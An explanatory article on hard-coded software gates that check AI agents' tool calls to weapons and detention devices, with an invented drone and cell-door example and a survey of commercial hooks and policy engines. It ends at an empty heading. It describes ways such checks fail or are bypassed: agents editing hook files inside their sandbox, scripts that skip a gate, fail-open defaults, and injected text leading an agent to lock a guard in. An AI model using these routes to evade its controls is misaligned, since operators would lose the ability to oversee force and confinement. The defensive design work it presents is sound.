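# Hard-coded software gates on AI tool calls that operate weapons or detention systems

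## Tool calls, actuators and gates

A hard-coded gate on an AI tool call is ordinary software that checks a request from an AI model before any other program acts on it, and either allows or refuses it. The request, called a *tool call*, is a structured message with a tool name and arguments, which other software carries out. A tool call may fetch a web page, edit a file or book a flight. It may also operate an *actuator*, a device that turns a command into a physical effect. Some actuators aim or release weapons, or bolt cell doors.

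Security engineers worked out in the early 1970s what a checking program has to satisfy before anyone can rely on it, and lawyers, soldiers and campaigners have argued for well over a decade about what a person must decide before a machine uses force. Gates on AI tool calls that operate weapons or detention systems involve both subjects, but the kind of software that sends the command is new. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute published in August 2025 after a workshop with about 140 experts, lists robotic arms and robots in open environments as agent tools, alongside calendars and code interpreters.

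### From the model's output to the device

A language model produces text, which has no effect until other software acts on it. Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services, starts from this point in *Agent Safety is a Box*. The *harness* is the ordinary software around the model that passes it information and executes its tool calls. The model and harness together make an agent, and they run in a loop in which the model emits a call, the harness executes it and returns the result as more text, and the model emits the next call.

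Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a published standard for connecting models to outside software, specifies the format of tool calls. The harness acts as a client and requests a list of available tools from a server. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description, and an input schema, which formally defines the tool's arguments and their types. The harness passes the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the harness sends the server a request with the tool's name and arguments. In the standard's example, the name is `get_weather` and the single argument is the location, New York.

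A tool call keeps the same form when the tool moves a steel bolt. Suppose a server connects to a building's electric locks and offers a tool named `set_lock`. The model emits a call with two arguments, door 14 and the state "locked". The harness parses the text and sends the request to the server, which translates it into a command for the lock's controller, and the controller drives the bolt.

Scout AI (2026), a US defence start-up, has announced such a path for military vehicles. The company says its Fury model reads each vehicle's documentation and tool definitions, then writes structured instructions for that vehicle's software interface, without changes to the flight controllers. TechSpot described a test in central California in which a model of more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of around 10 billion on the ground vehicle and the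 drones. The smaller models issued their own commands to the drive and flight systems, and the test ended when an explosive drone destroyed the target. Scout AI says Fury itself enforces limits on timing and "operational authorities", and describes no separate check between Fury and the vehicles.

Such a check could go at several points along the path. Code in the harness has the most context because it has access to the conversation, the user's identity and the earlier calls. But it is also closest to the agent, and an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the file that holds the rule.

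A *gateway* is a separate program, often on a separate machine, that every call must pass through. In Brooker's design, the agent runs in a sealed environment whose network settings block traffic to any address except the gateway, so a rule in the gateway still applies even if the harness malfunctions. However, the gateway has only the context supplied by the harness or its own records.

The last places to check a command are the device's own controller and the server in front of it. The controller can compare a command with its sensor readings, and it can check every command, including those a technician types by hand. It usually has no information about who wanted a door opened or why. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but it only recommends that clients ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. A designer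 can put checks at all of these points, and it would be odd to choose only one for a weapon.

### What makes a check a gate

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, give a definition that fits the whole subject, though they wrote it for airline customer service. A gate is a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, current state) → {allow, refuse}

and the same inputs always give the same answer. The gate reads the state of the system but writes nothing, and it calls no model. If it refuses, the tool never runs, and the model receives the reason in place of a result and may try something else. Where there are several gates they run in order, and one refusal is enough to stop the call.

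Some rules can't be applied without the third input. Brooker gives a rule that permits a refund only when the amount is below 500, which code can check from the call and the caller's identity. He also mentions a better rule, which limits each order to one refund of no more than the original price. To apply that rule, the code has to look up the order. Whether an agent may lock door 14 could likewise depend on whether someone is inside and whether the fire alarm is sounding.

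*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a further refinement, in which the gate suspends the call, works out what state the system would be in if the call ran, and checks that state against the policy. An entrance with two doors, only one of which may be open at a time, needs a rule like this because opening either door is harmless on its own.

The gate therefore depends on the accuracy of its records. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, lists among its assumptions that a compromised directory can supply a wrong address even when the monitor follows its rule correctly. Similarly, if an outdated database lists an occupied cell as empty, the gate will lock the door with someone inside.

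A "hard-coded" gate keeps its rule where the model cannot change it and reaches its verdict by comparing values, without using a model. An instruction in the model's prompt, such as "never unlock a cell at night", is instead text that the model processes along with everything else it is given, including any text an attacker has slipped into a document or a tool result. People can still change a gate's rule. Amazon's product lets them state a policy in ordinary English, which it converts into a formal language. The gateway runs the formal version, so if the conversion is faulty, the gate consistently enforces the wrong rule.

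The two other ways to stop a bad call are to train the agent's model to refuse it and to have a second model judge each call before it runs. The research literature leans towards fixed code. *ConfGuard* (2026), which itself proposes a gate for industrial maintenance agents, describes a deterministic policy outside the model as the dominant pattern of defence. But many production harnesses rely on a second model as judge, according to *Tether* (2026).

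A trained model can refuse a strike on an ambulance even if nobody wrote a rule about ambulances, and a judge model can read a command-line instruction and estimate what it would do. Fixed code can infer little from a command line's name and arguments, because a command line is a *general-purpose tool*, one that can produce many different effects. But a trained refusal is a tendency, and the right wording can defeat it. Brooker argues that training and careful prompting raise an agent's success rate but are not enough for safety, because people build agents for their flexibility. Reddy and colleagues point out that a judge is one more model call with a variable outcome. Where the harmful act has its own tool and arguments, as a weapon release normally would, a gate can apply an exact rule to it, and a judge is useful as an addition.

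### Names, arguments and defaults

The simplest rule is a *name check*, which depends only on which tool the model has called. A name check on `set_lock` can either block the agent from operating any lock or allow it to operate all of them. A rule that treats door 14 differently from the front entrance requires an *argument check*, which tests the values in the call, such as a target, a place or a door number.

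An input schema is a weak argument check. It can establish that the door number is an integer, but not that the agent should be operating that door. Reddy and colleagues call a tool "policy-permissive" if it runs every well-formed call, including calls that the operator's policy forbids. In their experiments, gates helped where tools were policy-permissive and added little where the tool already enforced its own conditions.

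Either kind of rule can use a *denylist*, which refuses only the calls it names, or an *allowlist*, which permits only the calls it names. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) makes the classic argument for the allowlist. It recommends basing access on permission rather than exclusion, an idea it credits to E. Glaser ten years earlier, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If someone leaves a legitimate call off an allowlist, the gate refuses it and a user soon complains. A dangerous call missing from a denylist goes through, and in normal use nobody may notice. This problem is worse when the list of tools changes. The Model Context Protocol, for example, allows a server to add tools over time, and under a denylist each new tool is available to the agent as soon as it appears.

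A gate can itself break, for example if its code crashes or the database it reads does not respond. It *fails closed* if it then refuses calls and *fails open* if it lets them through. Reddy and colleagues chose to make their gates fail open so that bugs in them do not block legitimate work. If a gate raises an error, the harness records it and runs the original call. This choice is defensible for airline bookings. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that leak private data, describes a stricter monitor that rejects unknown tools and disallowed arguments, and in which a verdict of "block" overrides every other.

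A gate that fails closed blocks every call when it breaks, and whether that is safe depends on the call. Failing closed is the obvious choice for a weapon release. It is less obvious for a lock, because the broken gate would also block a call to unlock the doors during a fire. It would likewise block a call to abort a strike already under way.

### The reference monitor

The standard against which security engineers measure a gate comes from a report for the US Air Force. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, considered computers that people with different security clearances had to share, and assumed that one of those people might be malicious. His answer was the *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a file or a device against a list of what that user may do. He attached three demands to it:

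- nobody can tamper with the mechanism;
- every access passes through it;
- it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson showed how a real machine, the Honeywell 635, failed. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so some accesses went unchecked. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. A language model used as the judge may perform well, but it is much harder still to verify because nobody can test it completely.

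The difficult requirement for AI agents is that every access pass through the gate. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares, and proposes moving enforcement down to the operating system boundary. If an agent can run a script that opens a network connection to the lock controller, it can bypass even a flawless gate on `set_lock`. Brooker's design uses a sealed environment for this reason. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are suspicious of systems that save time by remembering an earlier permission, because it may since have lapsed.

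Even a reference monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements does not prevent every failure. Anderson assumed that the system identifies its users reliably, that the equipment is physically protected, that communications are secure and that the hardware works. A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that is missing from its policy. If the policy permits a strike anywhere inside a grid square that contains a school, the monitor will allow a strike on the school.

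### People in, on and out of the loop

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend mechanisms that need two keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to defeat them. One of their examples is a nuclear weapon that fires only if two different people give the correct command. With an AI agent, one of the keys can be a person's approval, which the weapons debate has its own terms for.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by level of human involvement. With a *human in the loop*, the system acts only after a person approves the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a *human out of the loop*, the system selects targets and applies force without human involvement.

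These labels describe how the controls work, not how much judgment the person exercises. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. It cited Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, for the point that an operator who rubber-stamps engagements provides no effective oversight. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) grants that the loop image is appealing but calls it simplified.

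People also use the terms loosely. Scout AI describes a commander who approves Fury's plan before it starts, which is a human in the loop in the strict sense. Once the mission is running, Fury redirects vehicles and sequences follow-on actions by itself. The company describes this as "keeping a human operator in the loop for supervision", but an operator who supervises a system that acts by itself is on the loop.

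A gate can make the in-the-loop arrangement a requirement rather than a habit. It checks for a recorded human approval and blocks the call if there is none. It can confirm that somebody pressed the button, but not that they looked at the target first.

### Why force and confinement are a special case

General advice on AI agents already distinguishes actions by risk. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to TechInformed, the agencies call for human approval of actions that are high-impact or difficult to reverse, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and deleting critical records. NIST records severity and reversibility among the ways to sort tools by risk.

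Weapons and locks score badly on both. An organisation may be able to restore a deleted record from a backup, but it cannot revive someone killed by a weapon. Unlocking a cell does not give a wrongly held person back the time they spent in it, and someone locked in during a medical emergency may die before anyone notices the error.

It also matters who bears the harm. A company that lets an agent delete the company's own files takes the risk on itself. When an agent operates a weapon or a detention system, the operator gains speed, but the risk falls on the person targeted or detained, who did not agree to it, cannot opt out, and may never learn that software was involved. Wrongly allowing a call harms that person much more than wrongly refusing one harms the operator, who loses only time. This is a strong argument for allowlists on any call that applies force to a person or confines one.

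Human Rights Watch objects to autonomous weapons in policing partly on the ground that nobody can program or train them in advance for every situation, such as telling violent protesters from peaceful ones. The objection is aimed at weapons that choose their own targets, but hard-coded gates have a similar limit because they are also written in advance. A gate can restrict a weapon to a set area and set hours, and require a recorded approval. It can take into account whether someone is a threat only if another system or a person has already made that judgment and entered it.

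## A gate for a drone and a cell door, worked through

The base, tools, numbers and staff in this example are invented. An army base has one patrol drone, D1, which can drop an explosive payload, and a guardhouse with eight cells behind doors 11 to 18. An AI agent helps the duty staff run both. The agent has ten tools, and a gate on a separate machine checks every tool call before it reaches the drone or a door.

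Four of the tools only fetch information. `camera_query` returns video, `track_query` returns the type and position of an object that the base's sensors are following, and `drone_status` and `door_status` report on the devices. `log_note` adds a line to the duty log. `drone_route` sends the drone along a list of points, and `drone_return` brings it home. `payload_release` drops the payload, `set_lock` locks or unlocks one door, and `zone_edit` redraws the release zone, the only area where the drone may drop anything. Positions are in metres east and north on the base's map. The release zone runs from 2000 to 3000 east and 4000 to 5000 north.

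| Tool | Limits that no approval can lift | Approval also needed |
|---|---|---|
| `camera_query`, `track_query`, `drone_status`, `door_status` | The device or object is in the base's register | None |
| `log_note` | At most 500 characters | None |
| `drone_route` | The whole path stays inside the base's airspace | None |
| `drone_return` | The drone is in the register | None |
| `payload_release` | The point is inside the release zone; the register lists the target as a vehicle, within 25 metres of the point; the time is between 08:00 and 18:00 | Duty officer |
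| `set_lock` | Doors 11 to 18 only; no locking while the fire alarm sounds | Guard commander |
| `zone_edit` | Always refused | No approval possible |
| Any other tool | Always refused | No approval possible |

The table has no rule about who is inside the vehicle, because the register has no entry for occupants. The duty officer has to judge that before approving.

### How a real system writes such calls

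The invented tools resemble the interface to Lattice, software from the US defence company Anduril that connects sensors, vehicles and the people who operate them. Anduril publishes documentation for outside developers. Lattice's equivalent of a tool call is a *task*, which *Tasks overview* defines as a data structure for deliberate actions that an operator can have a machine or a team of machines carry out. The documentation calls the recipient an "agent", even when it is a camera or a person. "Asset" is less confusing here, because the AI agent is the one sending the calls.

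Each kind of task has a globally unique name made up of an organisation, a subject, a version and a title, such as `org.example.reconnaissance.v1beta.Objective` in Anduril's *Define a task*. Its arguments are fields with fixed types. A task that switches on a sensor has no fields, and a task that tracks an object has one field for the object's ID. A survey task has fields for a target, a flight pattern and limits on height and speed. In the reconnaissance example, the target is either the ID of an object on the shared map or a fixed point with latitude, longitude and altitude.

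Lattice also has a name check. Every asset publishes a catalogue of the tasks it can perform, and an operator can assign it only those. Anduril's *Integrate with Lattice Tasking*, an older guide, confirms that Lattice will not send an asset a task missing from its catalogue. This allowlist is based on the asset's abilities, so a drone that can drop a payload would list that task whether or not a particular AI agent should be able to request it. An operator can also override the catalogue from the screen or through a program, according to Anduril's *Listen for tasks*. The base's gate therefore needs a separate list of what this agent may do, stored where the agent cannot edit it.

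In Lattice, an operator ordinarily chooses an asset, fills in the details and approves the task by pressing "Execute Task", and Lattice then creates it. Programs can also create tasks. One of the projects in Anduril's *Sample apps* monitors the shared map and automatically sends an asset to orbit what it finds. The request fields in Anduril's *CreateTask* include one for the author, who may be a user or a service, but none specifically for a second person's approval.

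A military customer may well add approvals elsewhere, but the author field would be a poor substitute for them. In a sample from Anduril's *Command agents and operate on tasks*, the program itself fills in an operator's address as the author. Unless the server checks that field against the caller's credentials, it shows only who the caller claims is responsible.

### The checks in order

The base's gate can be written in a dozen lines of pseudocode:

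```
decide(call, state):
  try:
    rule = RULES[call.tool]                         # 1 allowlist
    args = parse_strictly(call.args, rule.schema)   # 2 schema
    real = resolve(args, state.register)            # 3 real devices
    if not rule.limits_hold(real, state):           # 4 zone, class, time
      return REFUSE
    if rule.approver exists:                        # 5 bound approval
      verify(call.approval, call.tool, real, rule.approver, state)
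    return ALLOW
  on any error:                                     # 6 fail closed
    return REFUSE
```

The code raises an error if the tool has no entry in the rules (step 1), the arguments don't fit (step 2), or the approval is faulty (step 5). Every error leads to the last line. The code has only one route to ALLOW, so a reviewer can more easily confirm that no call bypasses the checks.

At step 2, a strict schema makes every field compulsory and rejects any field it does not list. It also fixes the type and range of each value, so the text "14" does not count as the number 14. Many schemas are looser. Anduril's sample schema for a reconnaissance target lists an object ID and a point but requires neither, so an empty task passes. In the same sample, the sender runs the schema check, and if the schema file is missing, the program prints a notice and creates the task anyway. This is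 convenient on a developer's test system, but a gate that did the same would fail open.

The gate should refuse an incomplete call before any software fills in the missing values. Lattice uses a message format called Protobuf, which reads a missing number or option as zero. Anduril therefore advises developers to reserve zero for "invalid" in lists of options, and to use a special type for optional numbers so that software can distinguish a blank from a real zero. Without that distinction, a missing latitude and longitude would become a point in the Atlantic off West Africa.

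The gate needs to be this strict even if the model usually produces tidy output. *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, lists trusting that output as a common mistake. Teams validate what users type but not what the model generates, although an attacker who has influenced the model can use its tool-call arguments to carry an attack further.

In step 3, the gate looks up each identifier in the register and replaces it with the one device or object it refers to. It refuses the call if it finds no match or more than one. Staff may know the same cell door as "door 14", "014" or "B4", and a rule that compares text would treat these as three different doors.

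The gate has to resolve the call before it checks the limits because a Lattice task can give its target as either coordinates or an object's ID. A rule that compares coordinates with a zone can't check a task that contains only an ID, so the gate has to look up the object's location. Anduril's *GetTask* warns that object data attached to a task when it is created does not update while the task runs, so the gate has to do this lookup at the time of the call. It should then forward the resolved version and discard the original text, because the device might otherwise interpret "B4" differently from the gate.

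Step 4 applies the limits in the middle column of the table. For a route, the gate must check the lines between the listed points as well as the points themselves, because a straight line between two permitted points can cross a corner of forbidden airspace. The gate takes the time from its own clock, never from the call. The same inputs still give the same answer, as long as the clock counts as part of the state.

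*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a design that uses a similar order, the Open Agent Passport, a specification for authorising tool calls that Uchibeke's company also implements. The software first confirms that the agent's credential is active and that the requested ability is on its list. It then looks for a policy covering that ability and refuses the call if there is none. Next it applies the policy's limits, and finally it checks whether the call needs a person to review it. The median decision time over 1,000 measurements was 53 milliseconds, much less than a person needs to look at a screen.

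Uchibeke also invited people to attack the system for a $5,000 bounty. Under a permissive policy, they talked the model into the forbidden action 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, none of a comparable group's 879 attempts succeeded. This is good evidence that persuading the model is not enough to get a forbidden call past fixed code. It is weaker evidence about permitted calls that turn out to be harmful, which Uchibeke says his design does not defend against. The contest also could not test approvals, because his reference version cannot yet send a call to a person.

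### What a person can approve and what nobody can

The order of steps 4 and 5 makes the prohibition on releases outside the zone absolute. Such a release fails at step 4, before the gate checks the approval. If the gate checked the approval first and a valid one led straight to ALLOW, the duty officer could authorise a strike anywhere on the map.

The table contains two kinds of absolute prohibition. `zone_edit` is prohibited whatever its arguments, because the zone would not constrain an agent that could redraw it. `payload_release` and `set_lock` can be permitted, but never with certain arguments. A check on the tool's name alone can enforce only the ban on `zone_edit`.

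One way to choose between the two columns is to ask whether a single person on duty has the authority to permit the action. A guard commander can normally decide to lock a cell, so locking is open to approval. A duty officer cannot normally extend the area in which the base may use explosives, so the zone is absolute. The people who set the limit had time to consult a lawyer and look at a map, while an officer who receives an approval request may have half a minute and may get much of their information about the situation from the agent requesting approval.

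Absolute rules are sometimes wrong. An attacker may stop 50 metres outside the zone, or a faulty fire alarm may sound all afternoon while a violent prisoner stands in an unlocked cell. But the rules are absolute only for calls from the agent. A guard can still lock the cell with a key, and the base's commanders can redraw the zone through their own procedure, with two signatures and a record. Opening the cells in a fire should not depend on the gate at all. The base can't make exceptions at the agent's speed, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for force and confinement.

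A standing permission for the agent to lock doors would be simpler than asking each time, but it could make the agent what security engineers call a *confused deputy*, a program that uses its legitimate powers for the wrong person or purpose. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), who work at institutions of China's Ministry of Public Security, list this problem in *Agentao* among the threats to their own agent software, along with irreversible side effects. Their software treats the model's output as a proposal that the surrounding program must authorise, though they offer no formal guarantee of safety. On the base, a prisoner's written complaint might contain a sentence that leads the agent to lock a guard in. The door would lock under a standing permission, but if each call needed approval, the guard commander would first see a request to lock door 16 and could ask why.

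### How an approval is bound to a call

A plain "approved: yes" would be easy to misuse, because it could be attached to any call. A bound approval is valid for one call only. On the base, it works like this:

1. The gate finds that a call passes every limit but has no approval. It refuses the call and sends the resolved version to an approval service on another machine.
2. The service shows the duty officer the drone, the target and the point on a map, with live video.
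3. If the officer approves, the service computes a *digest* of the call. This is a short, fixed-length code that a mathematical function derives from the tool's name and arguments. Changing one digit of the call changes the digest completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second call with the same digest.
4. The service adds the officer's identity, an expiry time and a serial number, and signs the whole record with a secret key.
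5. The agent sends the call again with the signed record attached.

In symbols, with *H* for the digest function and *k* for the secret key, the approval is

*A* = (*H*(tool, arguments), approver, expiry, serial number), together with Sign(*k*, *A*)

The gate accepts it only if all of these conditions hold:

- the signature is genuine;
- the digest equals the gate's own digest of the call it has just received;
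- the approver has the role that the table requires;
- the expiry time is still in the future;
- no earlier call has used the serial number.

Every program that computes the digest must write the call in the same format. If one program writes 2410 and another writes 2410.0, the same call produces two digests and the gate refuses a legitimate request. Running the values together is worse, because the pairs (12, 345) and (123, 45) would both become 12345, and an approval for one point would also be valid for the other. Labelling each value with its field name and marking where it ends prevents this.

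The agent can carry the approval, because it cannot change the record without invalidating the signature. It must never hold the signing key, or it could approve its own calls. Amazon's cloud tools have a similar separation. A workflow pauses and issues a token, and an approval application resumes it once the reviewer has decided. According to AWS, the application holds the credentials and the reviewer deals only with the application. The approval page must also be out of the agent's control, because an agent that can operate the browser showing it can click "Approve". The base could require the officer's own card in a reader that has no connection to the agent's machine.

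Some approval software lets the reviewer edit a call's arguments before approving it. ai-tool-guard's *Approval*, the documentation of a small software library, describes this "approve with edits" mode, as well as approvals that expire. If the base used this mode, the digest would have to cover the edited call, so that the agent's original version stays blocked.

Even a valid signature cannot prove that the officer looked at the video or that the scene hasn't changed since the approval. A short expiry limits the risk of a change, and the base allows 60 seconds for a release and two minutes for a lock.

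### Five calls

At 14:01 the agent wants to see who is at the entrance.

`camera_query(camera="north gate", seconds=10)`

The tool is on the allowlist, the schema permits 1 to 60 seconds, and the register has one camera called "north gate", C-07. The call needs no approval. The gate allows it and forwards it with "C-07" in place of "north gate".

At 14:03 the agent asks for a release against a vehicle that the sensors have labelled T-31.

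`payload_release(drone="D1", target="T-31", east=3140, north=4420)`

The duty officer already approved this exact call when it appeared during a test of the approval screen. The drone exists, the register lists T-31 as a vehicle, and the coordinates match its position. But the release zone ends at 3000 east, so the point is 140 metres outside it. The gate therefore rejects the call at step 4, even though the officer's approval is genuine.

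At 14:10 a different vehicle, T-34, is inside the zone at 2410 east, 4385 north. The officer watches the video and approves a release at those coordinates. The vehicle then drives on. The agent checks the vehicle's position again and, 35 seconds after the approval, sends a call with updated coordinates.

`payload_release(drone="D1", target="T-34", east=2610, north=4385)`

The new point is in the zone, the target is the same vehicle, and the approval has 25 seconds left. But the approval's digest begins 9c1e and this call's digest begins 41b7, so the gate refuses the call at step 5. The agent followed the target the officer chose, as a helpful assistant might, but the officer looked at the ground around 2410 east, and there may be a farmhouse at 2610. If the agent sent the old coordinates, the digest would match, but the gate would still refuse the call because the vehicle is now 200 metres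 from that point and the limit is 25. The officer therefore has to look again before the agent can fire.

The call about the cell door comes at 14:27.

`set_lock(door=14, state="locked")`

The guard commander approved this call at 14:20, and the agent then spent seven minutes waiting for another tool. The door is in range, the fire alarm is silent and the digest matches, but the approval expired at 14:22, so the gate refuses the call and returns that reason. A medic may have gone into the cell since the approval. The agent can ask the guard commander for a new approval, which takes a few seconds.

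The last call uses a tool that did not exist when the staff wrote the rules. A week before the call, the company that supplies the door software updated its server, and an eleventh tool appeared in the agent's list.

`lock_corridor(corridor="B")`

The tool locks all eight cells at once. The allowlist has no entry for it, so the gate rejects the call at step 1 without checking what the tool does.

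Suppose the base had used a denylist instead. It would always refuse `zone_edit`, and would refuse `payload_release` and `set_lock` without an approval. When the staff wrote it, this list would have given the same results as the allowlist for all ten tools. But `lock_corridor` is not on the list, so the call would go through and eight doors would lock without anyone's approval, even though the gate's code had no mistake in it.

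The allowlist would also have blocked a harmless new tool, such as a battery forecast, until someone reviewed it. AWS recommends a register in which each tool has a fixed version and a review expiry date, and warns against keeping the register as a document that no gateway enforces. The same issue arises in a military system that is meant to grow. Anduril's *Lattice Schema Registry* describes how an outside organisation can publish a task for its own equipment and modify it as the integration develops.

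A changed tool can be harder to notice than a new one. The supplier might have kept the same list of tools but given `set_lock` an optional field called `scope`, with "corridor" as a possible value. Anduril's registry blocks changes that would break existing software, such as removing a field, but it permits new fields in an existing task. The name `set_lock` is already on the base's allowlist, so the call would pass step 1. The strict schema would refuse any call that used the new field. But if the supplier made "corridor" the default, an ordinary call to lock door 14 would lock all eight doors, and the call would look the same as before. The only protection against that is to keep the tool at one version and test it again before each update.

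### Why the device has to check as well

All of these checks depend on the agent having no other way to operate the door. Uchibeke's design similarly depends on the agent's framework checking the policy before every tool call, and it does not protect against a framework that an attacker has taken over.

The base therefore has the gate use its own key to sign every call it allows. The drone's controller and the lock controller refuse any command without that signature. They also recompute the digest and compare it with the one in the approval, in case something altered the command on the way. A technician who needs to test a lock by hand uses a different key, which works only from a panel in the guardhouse.

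The controller is also the best place to ensure that each approval is used only once. Reddy and colleagues define a gate as reading the system's state and writing nothing, so a gate can't mark an approval as used. If the agent sent the same approved call twice in quick succession, the gate might also pass both copies before either had taken effect. The controller handles commands one at a time and can keep a list of used serial numbers. Since the digest covers the identity of the drone or the door, each approval is valid at only one controller, and no central list is needed. The controller's list has to survive a restart, or cutting the power would make used approvals valid again until they expired.

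Lattice assets can refuse tasks too. Anduril's *Integrate an agent* advises developers to have the asset confirm the task type and check that the task's parameters are within its capabilities, and it provides an error code for rejection. The sample program logs an unsupported task type but then reports that it is executing the task, so developers have to add the refusal themselves. The advice covers only whether the asset can perform a task, so a controller on the invented base also has to check whether anyone authorised the task.

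Delays are another reason to check at the device. Lattice can retry delivery to assets that are often out of contact, according to Anduril's *Create task*. A release command with a valid approval could wait ten minutes for delivery, and the approval could expire in that time. The gate would have been correct to pass the command, but only a check on the drone can catch the expired approval. That check needs a reliable clock, so the drone should refuse the command if its clock has failed.

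Stopping an action should be handled differently from starting one. In Lattice, once an asset has received a task, any request to cancel the task goes to the asset, which may reject the request. In Anduril's example of a rejection, the reason given is that the task is already active. On the invented base, `drone_return` needs no approval, so it never has to wait for an officer's signature. The duty staff also need a recall button wired to the drone's own radio link in case the gate crashes.

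## Permission rules in commercial agents and what name matching misses

Developers can now buy much of the software needed to gate an agent's tool calls. Google and Anthropic let customers add their own checks to the companies' agents, and Amazon's cloud business sells a gateway with a policy language. The documented examples protect files, insurance records and refunds, but the mechanism would be the same for a tool that opened a cell door.

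### Hooks that run before a tool

A *hook* is a program the customer supplies, which the agent's software runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. Google's *Hooks* describes one that runs just before a tool call executes in the agent's *sandbox*, a sealed environment on a remote machine. When the agent calls a tool whose name matches a pattern the customer has written, the software pauses the agent and sends the hook the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier for the sandbox. The hook returns "allow" or "deny". If it includes a reason for a denial, the model receives that reason in place of a result.

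The main example is a hook that guards against file deletion. It applies to `code_execution`, the tool the agent uses to run commands and scripts. The hook converts the call's arguments to text and searches for `rm -rf`, a Unix command that deletes a folder and all its contents without asking for confirmation. If the hook finds that string, it denies the call. Otherwise, it allows it.

This is a crude argument check because it compares characters without working out what the command would do. It would refuse a harmless search of a manual for "rm -rf" and allow a deletion written in any other way. The hook also never runs for the separate `delete_file` tool in Google's agent. The example is a reasonable demonstration of how hooks work, but it is not adequate for protecting something valuable.

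Google treats every hook result except a clear denial as approval. The tool runs if the script crashes, if a web server acting as the hook returns an error, if the output is garbled, or if the hook exceeds its time limit, which is 30 seconds by default. Google does this so that a broken script doesn't stop the customer's application. Reddy and colleagues made the same choice for airline bookings. If the same rule applied to a weapon, an overloaded server would remove the check when the base was busiest.

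The hook's settings and script are also files inside the sandbox, where the agent has tools to write and delete files. Unless Google protects those files, the hook doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof. A customer can move the decision to an outside server, but the file that tells the software to consult that server is still in the sandbox.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, has a similar hook called PreToolUse. It receives the tool's name and arguments and, for a tool from an outside server, a record of where that server's definition came from. The hook can return "allow", "deny", "ask", which leaves the decision to the user, or "defer", which suspends the call until another program has collected a decision. If several hooks disagree, deny takes precedence, followed by defer, ask and allow.

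"Defer" is similar to the approval service on the invented base. The agent stops, the pending call stays in the saved session, and the hook runs again for the same call when someone resumes the session. But a deferred call has no time limit of its own, and Claude Code keeps the session for 30 days by default, so a hook that guarded a weapon would itself have to check how old the approval was.

Claude Code also lets most calls continue when a hook fails. It checks the hook's exit code, the number a program returns when it finishes. Code 2 blocks the call, but code 1, the usual Unix code for a failure, normally does not. If someone mistypes the path to the script, the hook never runs, and the only sign is a notice in the session's transcript. After a timeout, the call goes on to Claude Code's ordinary permission rules, which may still block it or prompt the user. Anthropic warns customers not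 to "count on a stalled hook to act as a gate".

Recent versions have a setting, `onFailure`, that makes a failed hook block the call, but the default varies. A hook written as a callback in Anthropic's developer kit blocks the call when it times out, and on Windows some failing hooks block the call if a separate program, Git Bash, is missing. An operator can be sure what a failed hook will do only by breaking it on purpose. Anthropic suggests testing this by setting `onFailure` to block, leaving the script missing and asking the agent to list a folder. The two large companies' agents are not the only ones that let calls through when a hook fails. According to the *Hooks Reference* for Command Code, another coding agent, the tool runs on any exit code except 0 and 2, and also when the hook exits normally but its output makes no sense.

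### Policy languages at a gateway

Amazon's product puts the rules outside the agent. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March that customers could attach a policy engine to its gateway. The rules are in Cedar, an open-source policy language. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that a rule has three parts. The effect is either "permit" or "forbid", the scope identifies the caller, the tool and the gateway, and the condition can test the call's arguments. A rule for the cell doors on the invented base might look like this:

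```
permit(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Doors__set_lock",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"guardhouse"
)
when { context.input.door >= 11 && context.input.door <= 18 };
```

AWS's engine refuses any request that no rule matches, and a matching "forbid" overrides any "permit". Forgetting a rule therefore leads to a refusal, whereas forgetting a hook leaves the request unchecked. This default only covers missing rules, so the operator still has to test what the gateway does when the policy engine stops responding.

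A Cedar rule in this product can read the caller's identity and the tool's declared input parameters. AWS does not let it use any other context, except a tool's output in one special case. The rule above can test the door number but cannot check whether the fire alarm is sounding. The staff could add a `fire_alarm` argument to the tool, but the agent would fill it in and so supply the evidence for its own request. Such a check needs separate code that reads the alarm directly. According to AWS, Dogwood, a newer language for the same product, can take account of earlier events in a session, which helps with violations spread over several calls.

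Customers can also undo default denial with a broad permit rule. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes an insurer that wants to keep policyholders from accessing one summary of claims. The first rule permits every authenticated user to call every tool on the gateway, and the second forbids the summary. The engine still denies by default, but the first rule permits everything the second doesn't forbid, so the result is a denylist. A buyer who asked only whether the engine denies by default would not find this out.

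Some Cedar policies are no longer purely hard-coded. In Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies*, a developer sets up a rule that blocks violent content when a confidence score passes a threshold. The threshold is fixed, but a model produces the score. Such a rule may be a useful addition, but a reviewer should not count it as a gate. Claude Code can also combine fixed rules with a model's judgment, since its hooks can include a prompt to a Claude model.

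### Two evaluations from March 2026

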